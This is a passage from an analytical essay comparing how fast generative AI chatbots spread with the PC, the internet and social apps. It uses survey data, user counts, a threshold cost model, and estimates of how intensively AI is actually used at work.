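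Of the alternative starting dates for generative AI, 2020 weakens the claim most. In June of that year, OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, a text-generating model from which it later developed ChatGPT. Counting from then, the 61.8 percent figure for spring 2026 falls at about year six. The internet was at about 52 percent in year six, estimated on the same straight line, and 60 percent in year seven. This starting date reduces generative AI's lead from almost two to one to about ten percentage points, or a little over a year. A modest bias in the online panel could account for a good part of the remaining lead.

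The table shows roughly how long each technology took to reach two levels of adoption, counting from different start dates. The date when PCs reached 60 percent is estimated from the 1997 and 2001 surveys.

| Technology and start date | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| PC, from the Apple II (1977) | 16 | 23 |
| PC, from the IBM PC (1981) | 12 | 19 |
| Internet, from the Mosaic browser (1993) | 7 | 9 |
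| Internet, from commercial traffic (1995) | 5 | 7 |
| Generative AI, from GPT-3 (2020) | under 4.2 | just under 6 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | under 1.7 | about 3.5 |

It is hard to defend 2020 as the date of a mass-market launch, because developers had to apply for access to GPT-3 and few consumers knew it existed. If the count for AI starts with an early product for specialists, the count for the internet should start earlier too. Counting from the 1993 release of Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, the internet reached 60 percent in year nine. Counting from the research networks of the 1970s would make the time far longer. One could also argue for a start before ChatGPT because the RPS definition of generative AI includes image generators such as Midjourney, which opened to the public in July 2022, but that would move the date by only four months.

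Generative AI has spread faster than the PC did, whichever plausible launch date is used. Computer use took about 19 years after the IBM PC's launch to reach the level that generative AI had reached by spring 2026. Generative AI would have to have launched in 2007 to have spread that slowly.

We can also compare the technologies without using start dates, by looking at how quickly adoption of each rose through the same range. Generative AI went from 44.6 to 61.8 percent in about a year and three quarters, or 9.8 points a year. The internet gained about 8 points a year between years two and seven, and at that rate would have taken a little over two years to rise as much. The PC went from about 40 percent in 1993 to 66 percent in 2001, and at that rate would have taken more than five years.

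By this measure, generative AI has spread only slightly faster than the internet. Most of its lead must come from the first 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, when use rose from almost nobody to 44.6 percent of working-age adults, or about 26 points a year. The RPS didn't ask about generative AI until nearly the end of that period, so it doesn't show how the fastest growth happened. It is very secure to say that generative AI spread faster than the PC, but the claim that it also spread faster than the internet depends on counting from ChatGPT's launch. That starting point seems right to me, given what ordinary people could use before then, but it is a judgement.

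### ChatGPT's billion users

OpenAI's own counts cover users worldwide, unlike the American surveys. The table gives the main milestones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the October 2025 figure at a developer conference. The others appear in the working paper by Bick and colleagues, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

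| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 15 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 18 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | over 100 million |

OpenAI aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). It missed that target by more than seven months because growth fell by more than half after October 2025. US media attributed the slowdown to stronger competition. That is plausible, since the RPS shows no matching slowdown among Americans over the same months, and people who switched to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude would still count as chatbot users in a survey.

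On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" across all its products, including the programming tool Codex. It did not say that the figure was weekly, though many readers took it as the weekly milestone. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users in August. The figure of 1.2 billion for late September may also include other products, since OpenAI described it as "our collective 1.2B weekly users". If so, part of the sudden acceleration in the last row comes from a change in what OpenAI was counting.

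### Apps that ran on devices people already had

People had to buy a computer, but they could use ChatGPT on phones and laptops they already owned. Social media apps had the same advantage, so they are a tougher comparison. The News in Data counted the months from each product's launch to its first billion users.

| Product | Launch used | Months to a billion | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 | Monthly |
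| Gemini | March 2023 | about 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | September 2017 | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | February 2004 | 103 | Monthly |

A product's monthly user count includes everyone who used it in any week of that month, so it can't be lower than the weekly count. ChatGPT must therefore have reached a billion monthly users before August 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 1.1 billion for May, which was month 42, but ChatGPT may have reached a billion earlier.

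Press comparisons give different figures for how long Facebook took to reach a billion users. The Agence France-Presse story that BNN Bloomberg carried in July 2026 put it at six years, while the other figure is 103 months, or more than eight and a half years. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in September 2012, 103 months after its launch at Harvard in February 2004. The six-year figure may instead count from September 2006, when Facebook first let in anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. ChatGPT was faster by either count, but the later date is arguably the fairer start, because ChatGPT was open to the general public from its first day.

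TikTok's growth comes much closer to ChatGPT's. For about its first two and a half years, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age, and it took only five months longer to reach a billion. Its count includes users it absorbed from another video app, Musical.ly, in August 2018, but leaves out users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

The pool of possible users has also grown. When Facebook reached a billion users, roughly 2.5 billion people were online, so it had about two in five of them. ChatGPT took less time to reach a billion weekly users, but by 2026 closer to 6 billion people were online, so it had only about one in six.

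By their owners' counts, Meta AI and Gemini reached a billion users sooner than ChatGPT did. This was largely because Meta and Google put them inside products that billions of people already used, such as WhatsApp and Android phones. It is hard to know how many of those users sought out a chatbot. In May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google claimed 900 million.

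ChatGPT is therefore among the fastest-growing free apps on record, but others have grown at comparable rates. Its lead is enormous only over the PC, which people had to buy.

### Growth outside the United States

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates chatbot use from web traffic. It divides the number of people who visit the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites in a month by the whole population, counting each person once, even if they visit more than one of the sites. The data come from the traffic firm Similarweb and cover 37 countries, including India, Brazil and the United States. On average, use rose from roughly 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. In Singapore, where use was highest, it rose from 36 to 63 percent.

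These levels are lower than those in the American survey because the OECD divides by the whole population, including small children and the very old, counts only people who visited in the past month, and misses anyone who uses a chatbot only through a phone app. Missing app users could also hide growth if people who start on the website later switch to the app. The European Union's statistical office asked people whether they had used generative AI in the past three months, and just under 33 percent of those aged 16 to 74 said they had in 2025. The OECD's average for the last quarter of that year was 27 percent.

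The ten-point increase during 2025 is almost the same as the one the RPS found among working-age Americans, whose adoption rose from 48.0 to 57.9 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Two very different methods therefore both show that adoption was still rising quickly. However, the OECD has no matching series for computers or the early internet, so its estimate can't be used to determine whether chatbots spread faster than either did in the other 36 countries.

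The 53 percent often given as the worldwide adoption rate of generative AI seems to be based on a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which puts "population-level adoption" at close to 53 percent within three years. The company SmarterX (2026) repeated this as "53% global population adoption". Stanford HAI credits the number to Bick and colleagues, who ran the US survey. It matches no single quarter of their series, but it may be the average of the four quarters of 2025, which is 52.6 percent.

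The misreading is easy to make because Stanford HAI, in the same chapter, follows the 53 percent with a country ranking that places the United States 24th, at 28.3 percent. The lower figure comes from a separate cross-country measure, apparently Microsoft's estimate from device data, which counts users differently from a survey. A reader who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that the world was far ahead of the United States. Fifty-three percent of the world's population would have been more than four billion people, at a time when ChatGPT had fewer than one billion weekly users and about a quarter of humanity was not online.

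## Why would phones, free access and plain language speed up adoption?

Chatbots spread much faster than the PC and somewhat faster than the internet, as one would expect if cost determined the speed of adoption. A PC buyer in the early 1980s had to buy a whole computer. An internet subscriber in the 1990s often owned one already but needed a modem and a contract, and most ChatGPT users already had everything they needed. In their working paper, Bick and colleagues treat the decision to adopt a technology as depending on its benefits and cost, and suggest low cost as one likely reason AI spread so quickly outside work. A pattern across only three technologies is weak evidence, though, so it helps to work out what else a fall in cost should change.

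### A threshold model

Suppose a person adopts a technology when the benefit they expect from it, b, is greater than the adoption cost, c. The cost combines money and time:

c = m + wh

Here m is the money a person must spend, h is the hours they need to set up and learn the technology, and w is the value of an hour of their time. The adoption rate is the share of people for whom b exceeds c.

If a PC costs $4,000 in today's money and takes 50 hours to learn, and an hour is worth $20, its adoption cost is 4,000 + 20 × 50, or $5,000. The adoption cost of a free chatbot that takes half an hour to learn is $10. The table shows ten invented people and assumes that each expects the same benefit from either technology, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of cost. The last column assumes that the PC's whole adoption cost falls by a fifth every year.

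| Person | Expected benefit | Adopts at $5,000? | Adopts at $10? | Years until the PC is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| B | $6,000 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| C | $2,500 | No | Yes | 3.1 |
| D | $1,200 | No | Yes | 6.4 |
| E | $600 | No | Yes | 9.5 |
| F | $200 | No | Yes | 14.4 |
| G | $100 | No | Yes | 17.5 |
| H | $40 | No | Yes | 21.6 |
| I | $5 | No | No | 31.0 |
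| J | $0 | No | No | Never |

Two of the ten people adopt the PC at the start, half have adopted it after nine and a half years, and H adopts it only after more than two decades. Everyone from A to H would gain from the chatbot on its first day, so the only delays are hearing about it and getting round to trying it. Chatbot adoption therefore depends on how fast news spreads rather than on how fast prices fall, as it does for the PC. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, suggests that this news has spread quickly, since roughly nine in ten had heard at least a little about chatbots, up from about seven in ten in August 2024.

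A cheap technology should also attract more users who gain little from it. The least keen PC owner at the starting price expects $6,000 of benefit, while the least keen chatbot user expects $40. Uncertainty about the benefit adds more of these users. Suppose ten people each think a product has a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000 to them and will otherwise be useless. Each expects a benefit of $100, so all ten will try it if it costs $10, and on average nine will give it up. If it costs $5,000, nobody will try it, including the one person who would have kept it at $10.

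Price should have little to do with the gaps that remain. Even if the chatbot took no time to learn, only Person I would join. Person J expects no benefit, perhaps because J isn't interested, doesn't know what the product does, or distrusts it enough to cancel out whatever it offers. Pew's non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason more often than any other, but price wasn't among the five reasons Pew offered, so their answers can't rule out price.

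*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and that adoption varies substantially among people doing very similar work. Price is unlikely to explain much of this difference, since most of these people could use the same free products, but employers' rules might. The economists call adoption "widespread but shallow", where "shallow" refers to the share of workers who use AI in each occupation, not to how much each user gains.

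### Phones and connections

A home computer in 1984 did all its own processing, so the household had to buy the processor and memory. A chatbot runs in the provider's data centres, on very expensive hardware that the user doesn't have to buy. The user's phone sends the question and displays the answer, which an old or cheap phone can do nearly as well as a new one.

Nearly all working-age Americans had the necessary equipment before ChatGPT appeared. In 1984, 8 percent of households had a computer. By 2016, 89 percent did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2018), which by then counted smartphones and tablets as computers. In Pew's polling, smartphone ownership among adults rose from 35 percent in 2011 to about 91 percent in 2025. Bick and colleagues cite a 2022 government survey in which 96.8 percent of people aged 18 to 64 lived in a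 household with internet access, so m was zero for almost everyone in the population they study.

That base took a long time to build. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States* puts the smartphone's rise to majority use at about a decade, and smartphones relied on mobile networks and an internet that had already spread. Chatbot adoption looks slower if those years are included, and there is some reason to include them when measuring how long society took to reach the point where half of adults could use such a tool. But the earlier spending is irrelevant to an individual's decision to use a chatbot, because people bought their phones to call, text and take photographs, and would have kept them if ChatGPT had never existed.

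These phones are getting more expensive to replace, partly because of AI. In December 2026 the technology site Android Authority linked rising prices to a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres buy in large quantities.

People who already have a working phone can put off replacing it and keep using a chatbot. The shortage raises the cost of adoption for people who don't yet have a smartphone and would have bought a cheap one. They are rare among working-age Americans and much more common in poorer countries, so the shortage seems more likely to slow the spread of chatbots there than in the United States.

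### Free access

OpenAI has offered a free version of ChatGPT since its launch, and in April 2024 it began letting people use the chatbot without an account. That removed another small obstacle, since signing up takes a few minutes and some people dislike giving out personal details.

In the threshold model, if the chatbot cost $20 a month and people expected to use it for a year, c would rise from $10 to $250. F, G and H would drop out, leaving five users instead of eight. A, who expects a benefit of $12,000, would still use it. A company that gives its product away therefore gains mostly users to whom it is worth little, at least when they start.

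Each reply uses computing power that the provider has to pay for, so free access is a subsidy that companies offer because they expect to earn money in other ways. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has an AI agent called Muse that can carry out tasks such as shopping. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) adds that Meta means to keep Muse free for most people and charge those who want the most advanced models or heavier use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than the few hundred dollars a year he said the company's existing apps earn. He also said that Muse would need a great deal of computing power in the near term.

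Home computer makers were less able to sell at a loss, because each sale below cost lost money immediately and few companies had a way to earn it back. Texas Instruments left the home computer business in 1983 after heavy losses in that year's price war. AI companies can run losses for longer while investors or a profitable advertising business support them. But the near-zero cost in the model depends on that support, and a company that withdrew its free version would presumably lose its least committed users first.

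### Ordinary language instead of commands

In 1984, someone who wanted to scale a recipe from four servings to six could use Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet program. They had to load the program from a diskette, type each ingredient and quantity into its own cell, enter a formula such as +B2*6/4, and copy it down the column. Doing the arithmetic by hand would have taken about two minutes, which may be why few people bought a computer for recipes. Today, someone can paste the recipe into a chatbot and ask for six servings.

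Ordinary language makes chatbots quicker to learn. Users don't have to memorise commands, and a misspelt request usually works. If the answer isn't what they wanted, they can explain what was wrong and ask again. They can also ask the chatbot what it can do, whereas a DOS user who had forgotten a command had to find the manual.

The best evidence that plain language matters comes from GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI offered to developers from 2020. It accepted ordinary English but tended to continue a text instead of answering it. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a list of similar instructions about gravity and relativity. Users learned to get around this by writing the beginning of the document they wanted. OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers using GPT-3 in March 2021. It dropped the waiting list that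 November, so anyone in a supported country could sign up for a year before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT, which used a related model trained to hold a conversation, had a million users within five days.

ChatGPT was also free, whereas OpenAI charged for GPT-3 once a user had spent a small free credit. ChatGPT gave better answers too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of plain language from the effects of free access and quality. It does show that a capable model could be on sale for a year without attracting the general public.

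Plain language lowers c, but people also need a reason to want the product, as smart speakers show. Amazon's Echo takes spoken requests in ordinary language, costs far less than a phone, and has been on general sale in the United States since 2015. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that only about a third of adults had any smart speaker in February 2026, when about half used chatbots. For most of the years since 2015, smart speakers could do little beyond playing music, setting timers and answering simple questions.

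### Starting is easier than using it well

Plain language reduces the skill needed to start using a tool much more than the skill needed to use it well. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, but they may need to mention a kidney condition to get a useful answer, and they may not notice a mistake in the answer without the knowledge they were missing in the first place.

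About one in five adults told Pew that they were highly confident about using chatbots. Slightly more were somewhat confident, and about one in ten had little confidence or none. The remaining half did not use chatbots. Among users, roughly two in five were highly confident and one in five had little or no confidence.

People who don't feel confident using chatbots use them anyway, which suggests that skill is no longer much of a barrier to entry. Someone who lacked confidence with DOS would probably have avoided the computer. But confidence is a poor guide to competence, since a person who has caught several chatbot errors may feel less sure of their ability than one who never checks an answer.

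People can start using a chatbot and do much of the learning afterwards, whereas a PC required much of it before the machine was useful. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they started and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can only go up. OpenAI also excluded people who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account. Still, the rise in messages suggests that many people begin with a small use and find others later. Having to pay $5,000 to start would have discouraged them from doing so.

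### Many languages

Using an early personal computer mostly meant using English. The commands in DOS and BASIC were English words or abbreviations, and a software company had to translate its menus, messages and manuals to sell abroad. Many smaller languages never had enough buyers to justify the expense. A language model is trained on text in many languages, so the same product can answer in Spanish or Burmese without a separate edition, though usually less well in languages with little written material online.

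According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023, though all three started from very small shares.

English is still over-represented among ChatGPT's users. It is the main language of nearly half of them, but fewer than one in five people in the world speak it, including as a second language. Some of these users may speak English as a second language and get better answers in it. Support for other languages matters most for the worldwide totals. It can explain only a little of the American adoption curve, since about four-fifths of Americans speak only English at home.

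### Chatbots inside other products

Some people start using generative AI without deciding to or making any effort, because Google and other search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results whether or not users ask for them. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read these summaries, and another tenth weren't sure. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, at least one adult in ten must read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

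Building chatbots into existing products doesn't seem to have driven the original surge. Microsoft put Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta and Google put their assistants into messaging apps and phones. If this were the main cause, these companies should have been far ahead of ChatGPT, which began with no search engine, messaging app or office suite to promote it. But in late 2024, 28 percent of the working-age adults surveyed by Bick and colleagues used ChatGPT, 17 percent used Gemini, and 14 percent used tools embedded in other software. In Pew's 2026 survey, ChatGPT still led with 44 percent of all adults, against about a quarter for Gemini and less for Copilot and Meta AI.

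Muse is a clearer example of how an existing customer base can speed up adoption. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it on September 8 as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Unlike with Meta AI, people have to download Muse and set it up, so its figures reflect some deliberate choice. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million US downloads in the first 40 days. Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reports that only 11 other apps, most of them games, had done as well.

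Meta could promote Muse to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps every day. It also advertised Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took 23 percent of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39 percent in October, though EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) points out that these shares don't reveal the dollar amount. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the 10 million came from free promotion in its apps, from paid advertising or from the product's appeal. The total is under 3 percent of the two countries' population and small next to the audience Meta can reach.

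Fewer people used Muse regularly than set it up. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, and that more than 4 million used it in some way. The larger group may include people who only read the suggestions Muse makes unprompted. Сизов reports that by October, about a quarter of those who had set it up used it daily.

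Muse nonetheless kept more of its users than its competitors did, according to Sensor Tower. In the United States, 30 percent remained after seven days and 23 percent after fourteen, compared with averages of 19 and 16 percent for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. Promotion alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since people who download an app because of an advertisement usually abandon it sooner. Early figures can still mislead. Threads, another Meta app, let people join with their Instagram accounts and gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023. It lost more than half of its daily users within weeks, although it later recovered.

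### Home and work

An office worker in 1984 used a computer the employer had bought and usually learned it during paid hours, while a family had to buy its own and learn it in their free time. If the price and the time needed to learn were what slowed the PC's spread, chatbots should have a much bigger lead over it at home than at work.

The working paper's original figures closely fit this prediction. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 34 percent of working-age adults used generative AI outside work, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC's launch. At work, the rates were 27 and 25 percent. The corrected estimates from Bick and colleagues raise both AI figures. They also allow a comparison the same length of time after launch, because the first quarter of 2026 was as long after ChatGPT's launch as October 1984 was after the IBM PC's.

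| | At work | Outside work | AI's lead at work | AI's lead outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, October 1984 | 25% | 5% | | |
| Generative AI, late 2024, working paper | 27% | 34% | 2 points | 29 points |
| Generative AI, late 2024, corrected | 32% | 38% | 7 points | 33 points |
| Generative AI, early 2026 | 43% | 51% | 18 points | 46 points |

AI's lead over PCs is 26 to 28 points larger outside work than at work in every row, so the contrast remains after the revision. But the revision contradicts the claim that chatbots had no advantage where the cost to the user was already low. Bick and colleagues now conclude that AI use at work has grown faster than PC use did, and by early 2026 the difference was large.

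One possible reason is that cost mattered at work too, but to the employer, who had to spend thousands of dollars on each PC. An employee who wanted one could hardly bring it from home, whereas anyone can open a free chatbot in a browser at their desk. In the working paper, Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who remembers employees signing up for Box on their own in the early 2010s and bringing it into their firms without the IT department. If workers have done the same with chatbots, low cost also explains part of the lead at work, and the 26 to 28 points understate the effect of cost.

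The figures could also overstate the effect of easier access, because chatbots may be more useful at home than a 1984 computer was. That computer usually wasn't connected to other computers, and many owners used it mainly for games or for learning about computers. The survey questions also differ, since the AI question covers everything outside a person's job, including college work, while the PC question covered only use at home.

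Kominski's census tables help separate access from usefulness. About 9 percent of adults lived with a computer in 1984, and 53 percent of those adults used it, so about 5 percent of all adults used a computer at home. Even if everyone who had one had used it, the rate would have been only 9 percent, so most of the gap between the PC and the chatbot comes from people who had no computer at home. Not all of them were short of money, since few families had bought a computer even after the price war. Some were therefore not interested in having one, but no survey from the time shows how many.

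### Does every new technology spread faster than the last?

A rival explanation is that chatbots spread faster than PCs because they came later. *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), a report for a technology industry association, states that "each general purpose technology has been adopted faster than the prior one". DataHub makes a similar point by comparing the telephone, which took roughly 80 years to approach saturation in American households, with the smartphone, which took about a decade to reach a majority. This comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because near-saturation takes much longer to reach than a majority.

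The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn gave the idea much firmer support in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. This trend began long before phones and free apps, so they can't be its only cause.

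However, an adoption lag measures how late a technology arrives in a country, while the puzzle about chatbots is how quickly they spread within a country after arriving. The two can change in different ways. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries used technologies had widened.

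Television is also a counterexample to the rule as Wagener states it, at least for consumer products. About 9 percent of American households had a set in 1950, and 87 percent had one in 1960. The PC came three decades later and took far longer to reach a majority of homes. A basic television in 1950 cost around $200, or about three weeks of a typical family's income, and a Commodore PET in 1977 cost about as many weeks' income, so price doesn't explain the difference. But a television needed almost no learning, and everyone in the family could see what it was for. In the model, m was similar for both products, but for television h was close to zero and b was high for nearly everybody.

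Where later technologies do spread faster, part of the reason may be that they are easier to start using. Television relied on homes that already had electricity, the early internet relied on telephone lines, and chatbots rely on phones and the internet. Because each network makes the next product easier to adopt, later products tend to be easier to start using, and it is hard to separate the two effects in the data.

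Modern electric cars, which are still expensive, went on general sale in the United States at the end of 2010, and fourteen years later they made up less than a tenth of new car sales. This suggests that being new is not enough to make a technology spread quickly, though the comparison with a free app is rough because cars last a long time and drivers worry about charging.

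## How much do the people counted as users actually use chatbots?

By spring 2026, 62 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much they used it. Narayanan raised this objection in 2024 and developed it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity, expect its effects to arrive gradually, and think adoption figures badly exaggerate how far it has spread.

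### The case that adoption is slower than it looks

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which means making a technology available, from diffusion, which means people using it. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new AI feature overnight, but each of them still has to learn which tasks it helps with and when to trust it. Their employers may also have to change procedures or job descriptions before the feature is of much use. Factory owners faced the same problem with electric motors. Many at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little, and it took decades to redesign factories around small motors on individual machines.

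In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, free access removes only one of several delays. They accept that it probably sped up diffusion slightly, and that AI's spread feels much faster than the internet's did. A family in the 1990s could put off thinking about the internet until computers got cheaper. Today people who hear about a new use for AI can try it at once, so they have to decide whether to ignore it.

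Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. But users had to choose these models themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. This suggests that an awkward menu was part of the obstacle, and a company can fix a menu much faster than people change their habits.

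Surveys of AI use can count people who don't use chatbots. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but its count included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Instagram. A social network is of little use until other people join, whereas ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They add that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later, but it had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

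In August 2024, about 40 percent of working-age adults told Bick, Blandin and Deming that they used generative AI. The economists estimated that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours. Narayanan puts the two figures side by side in his slides.

The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the 40 percent includes people who used AI only outside work, while the estimate of hours covers only work and counts every non-user as zero. About 76 percent of workers hadn't used AI for their jobs in the previous week, so the share of hours could not have gone much above 24 percent even if everyone else had used it all day. If that 24 percent had each used it for one hour of an eight-hour day, the share would have been 3 percent. A figure near the top of the range would therefore mean that a minority of workers used AI substantially.

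### From survey answers to work hours

Bick and colleagues asked people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week how many workdays they had used it on, and for how long on those days. People chose from a few broad answers, so the economists could calculate only the minimum and maximum time each person might have spent using it.

Suppose a person worked 40 hours over five days, used AI on some but not all of those days, and spent between 15 minutes and an hour on it on each day they used it. In the first version of the estimate, their minimum use was 15 minutes on one day, or 0.6 percent of their working hours. The maximum was 59 minutes on each of four days, or 9.8 percent.

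In November 2024, the economists replaced the answer "some but not all" workdays with two answers, one day and more than one. If the same person had used AI on several days, the minimum was now two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3 percent, and the maximum was still about 10 percent. The economists also split the longest daily answer, "more than an hour", into one to four hours and more than four. About 8 percent of users chose more than four. Someone who used AI that much on all five workdays must have used it for at least 20 hours, but the old answer would have shown only that they used it for at least five.

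With these finer answers, Bick and colleagues estimated that the 21.7 percent of workers who used AI at work in a given week used it for 6.0 to 24.9 percent of their work hours. That comes to 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all work hours, which they rounded to "between 1 and 5 percent". Weekly use at work was slightly lower in November than in August, so the estimate probably rose because the survey measured time better, not because people used AI more.

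In the published version of the study, from 2026, Bick and colleagues revised their range for the same period from 0.5 to 3.5 percent up to 1 to 7 percent. Most of the change probably comes from correcting for the order of their questions, which also raised their estimate of weekly use at work from 23 to 27 percent of employed people. Comparing the original range with a current figure would therefore count some of the improvement in measurement as growth.

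The newest estimate is that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent around the end of 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Both figures are midpoints between minimum and maximum estimates, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The midpoint will be too high if most people who choose "15 minutes to 1 hour" spend about 20 minutes.

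AI use is well above average in some occupations. In computing and mathematical jobs, AI assisted 15.1 percent of hours in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 9.2 percent in late 2024. The share did not rise steadily between those dates and fell to 9.7 percent in late 2025, so the latest increase may be partly noise.

An hour "assisted" by AI is one in which someone actively used it, so the number of such hours is a poor measure of the benefit. Bick, Blandin and Deming therefore also ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates the saving at 1.4 percent of all work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is about 52 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI.

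People have to imagine a week without AI to answer this question, and they may forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes. The time they save also doesn't always go into extra work. Bick and colleagues note that workers may take it as a break if their employers don't know about the saving.

Almost all the growth in time saved seems to have come from new users. Figures in Allen imply that about 26 percent of employed people used generative AI for work each week in late 2024. Averaged over those users alone, the time saved was about 5.4 percent of their hours. By spring 2026, 39 percent used it weekly, and the average saving per user was 5.5 percent. AI-assisted hours, averaged the same way, were roughly 15 or 16 percent of users' time at both dates. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily". That may be true even though the averages barely moved,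 because newcomers who start with light use would pull them down.

### Daily users and occasional users

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. About a quarter of adults used them daily, including 12 percent who used them several times a day and 4 percent who used them "almost constantly". The remaining users, also about a quarter of adults, used them several times a week or less.

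About half of Pew's chatbot users therefore use them every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that only a quarter of generative AI users use it daily. Different definitions of "daily" probably explain much of the gap. In the RPS, a daily user must have used AI every day of the previous week. Pew asks people how often they generally use chatbots, and someone who skips most Sundays could reasonably answer "about once a day".

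The Stanford lab also reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week. This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because far fewer would be weekly users if most had tried a chatbot once and lost interest. The 62 percent includes many light users, but few of them seem to have stopped using chatbots.

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The table combines results from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

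| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 15% | 16% |

Two-fifths of the 53 percent of employees Gallup counts as AI users use it less than a few times a week, and some may have used it only three or four times all year. The share of employees using it this infrequently went from 22 percent in August 2025 to 21 percent a year later, while the share using it at least a few times a week rose by nine points. Gallup's results suggest that users are becoming more regular, which the RPS estimates of time per user don't clearly show. Both could be right if people are using AI on more days but for no more time in total.

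### Why surveys of work use disagree

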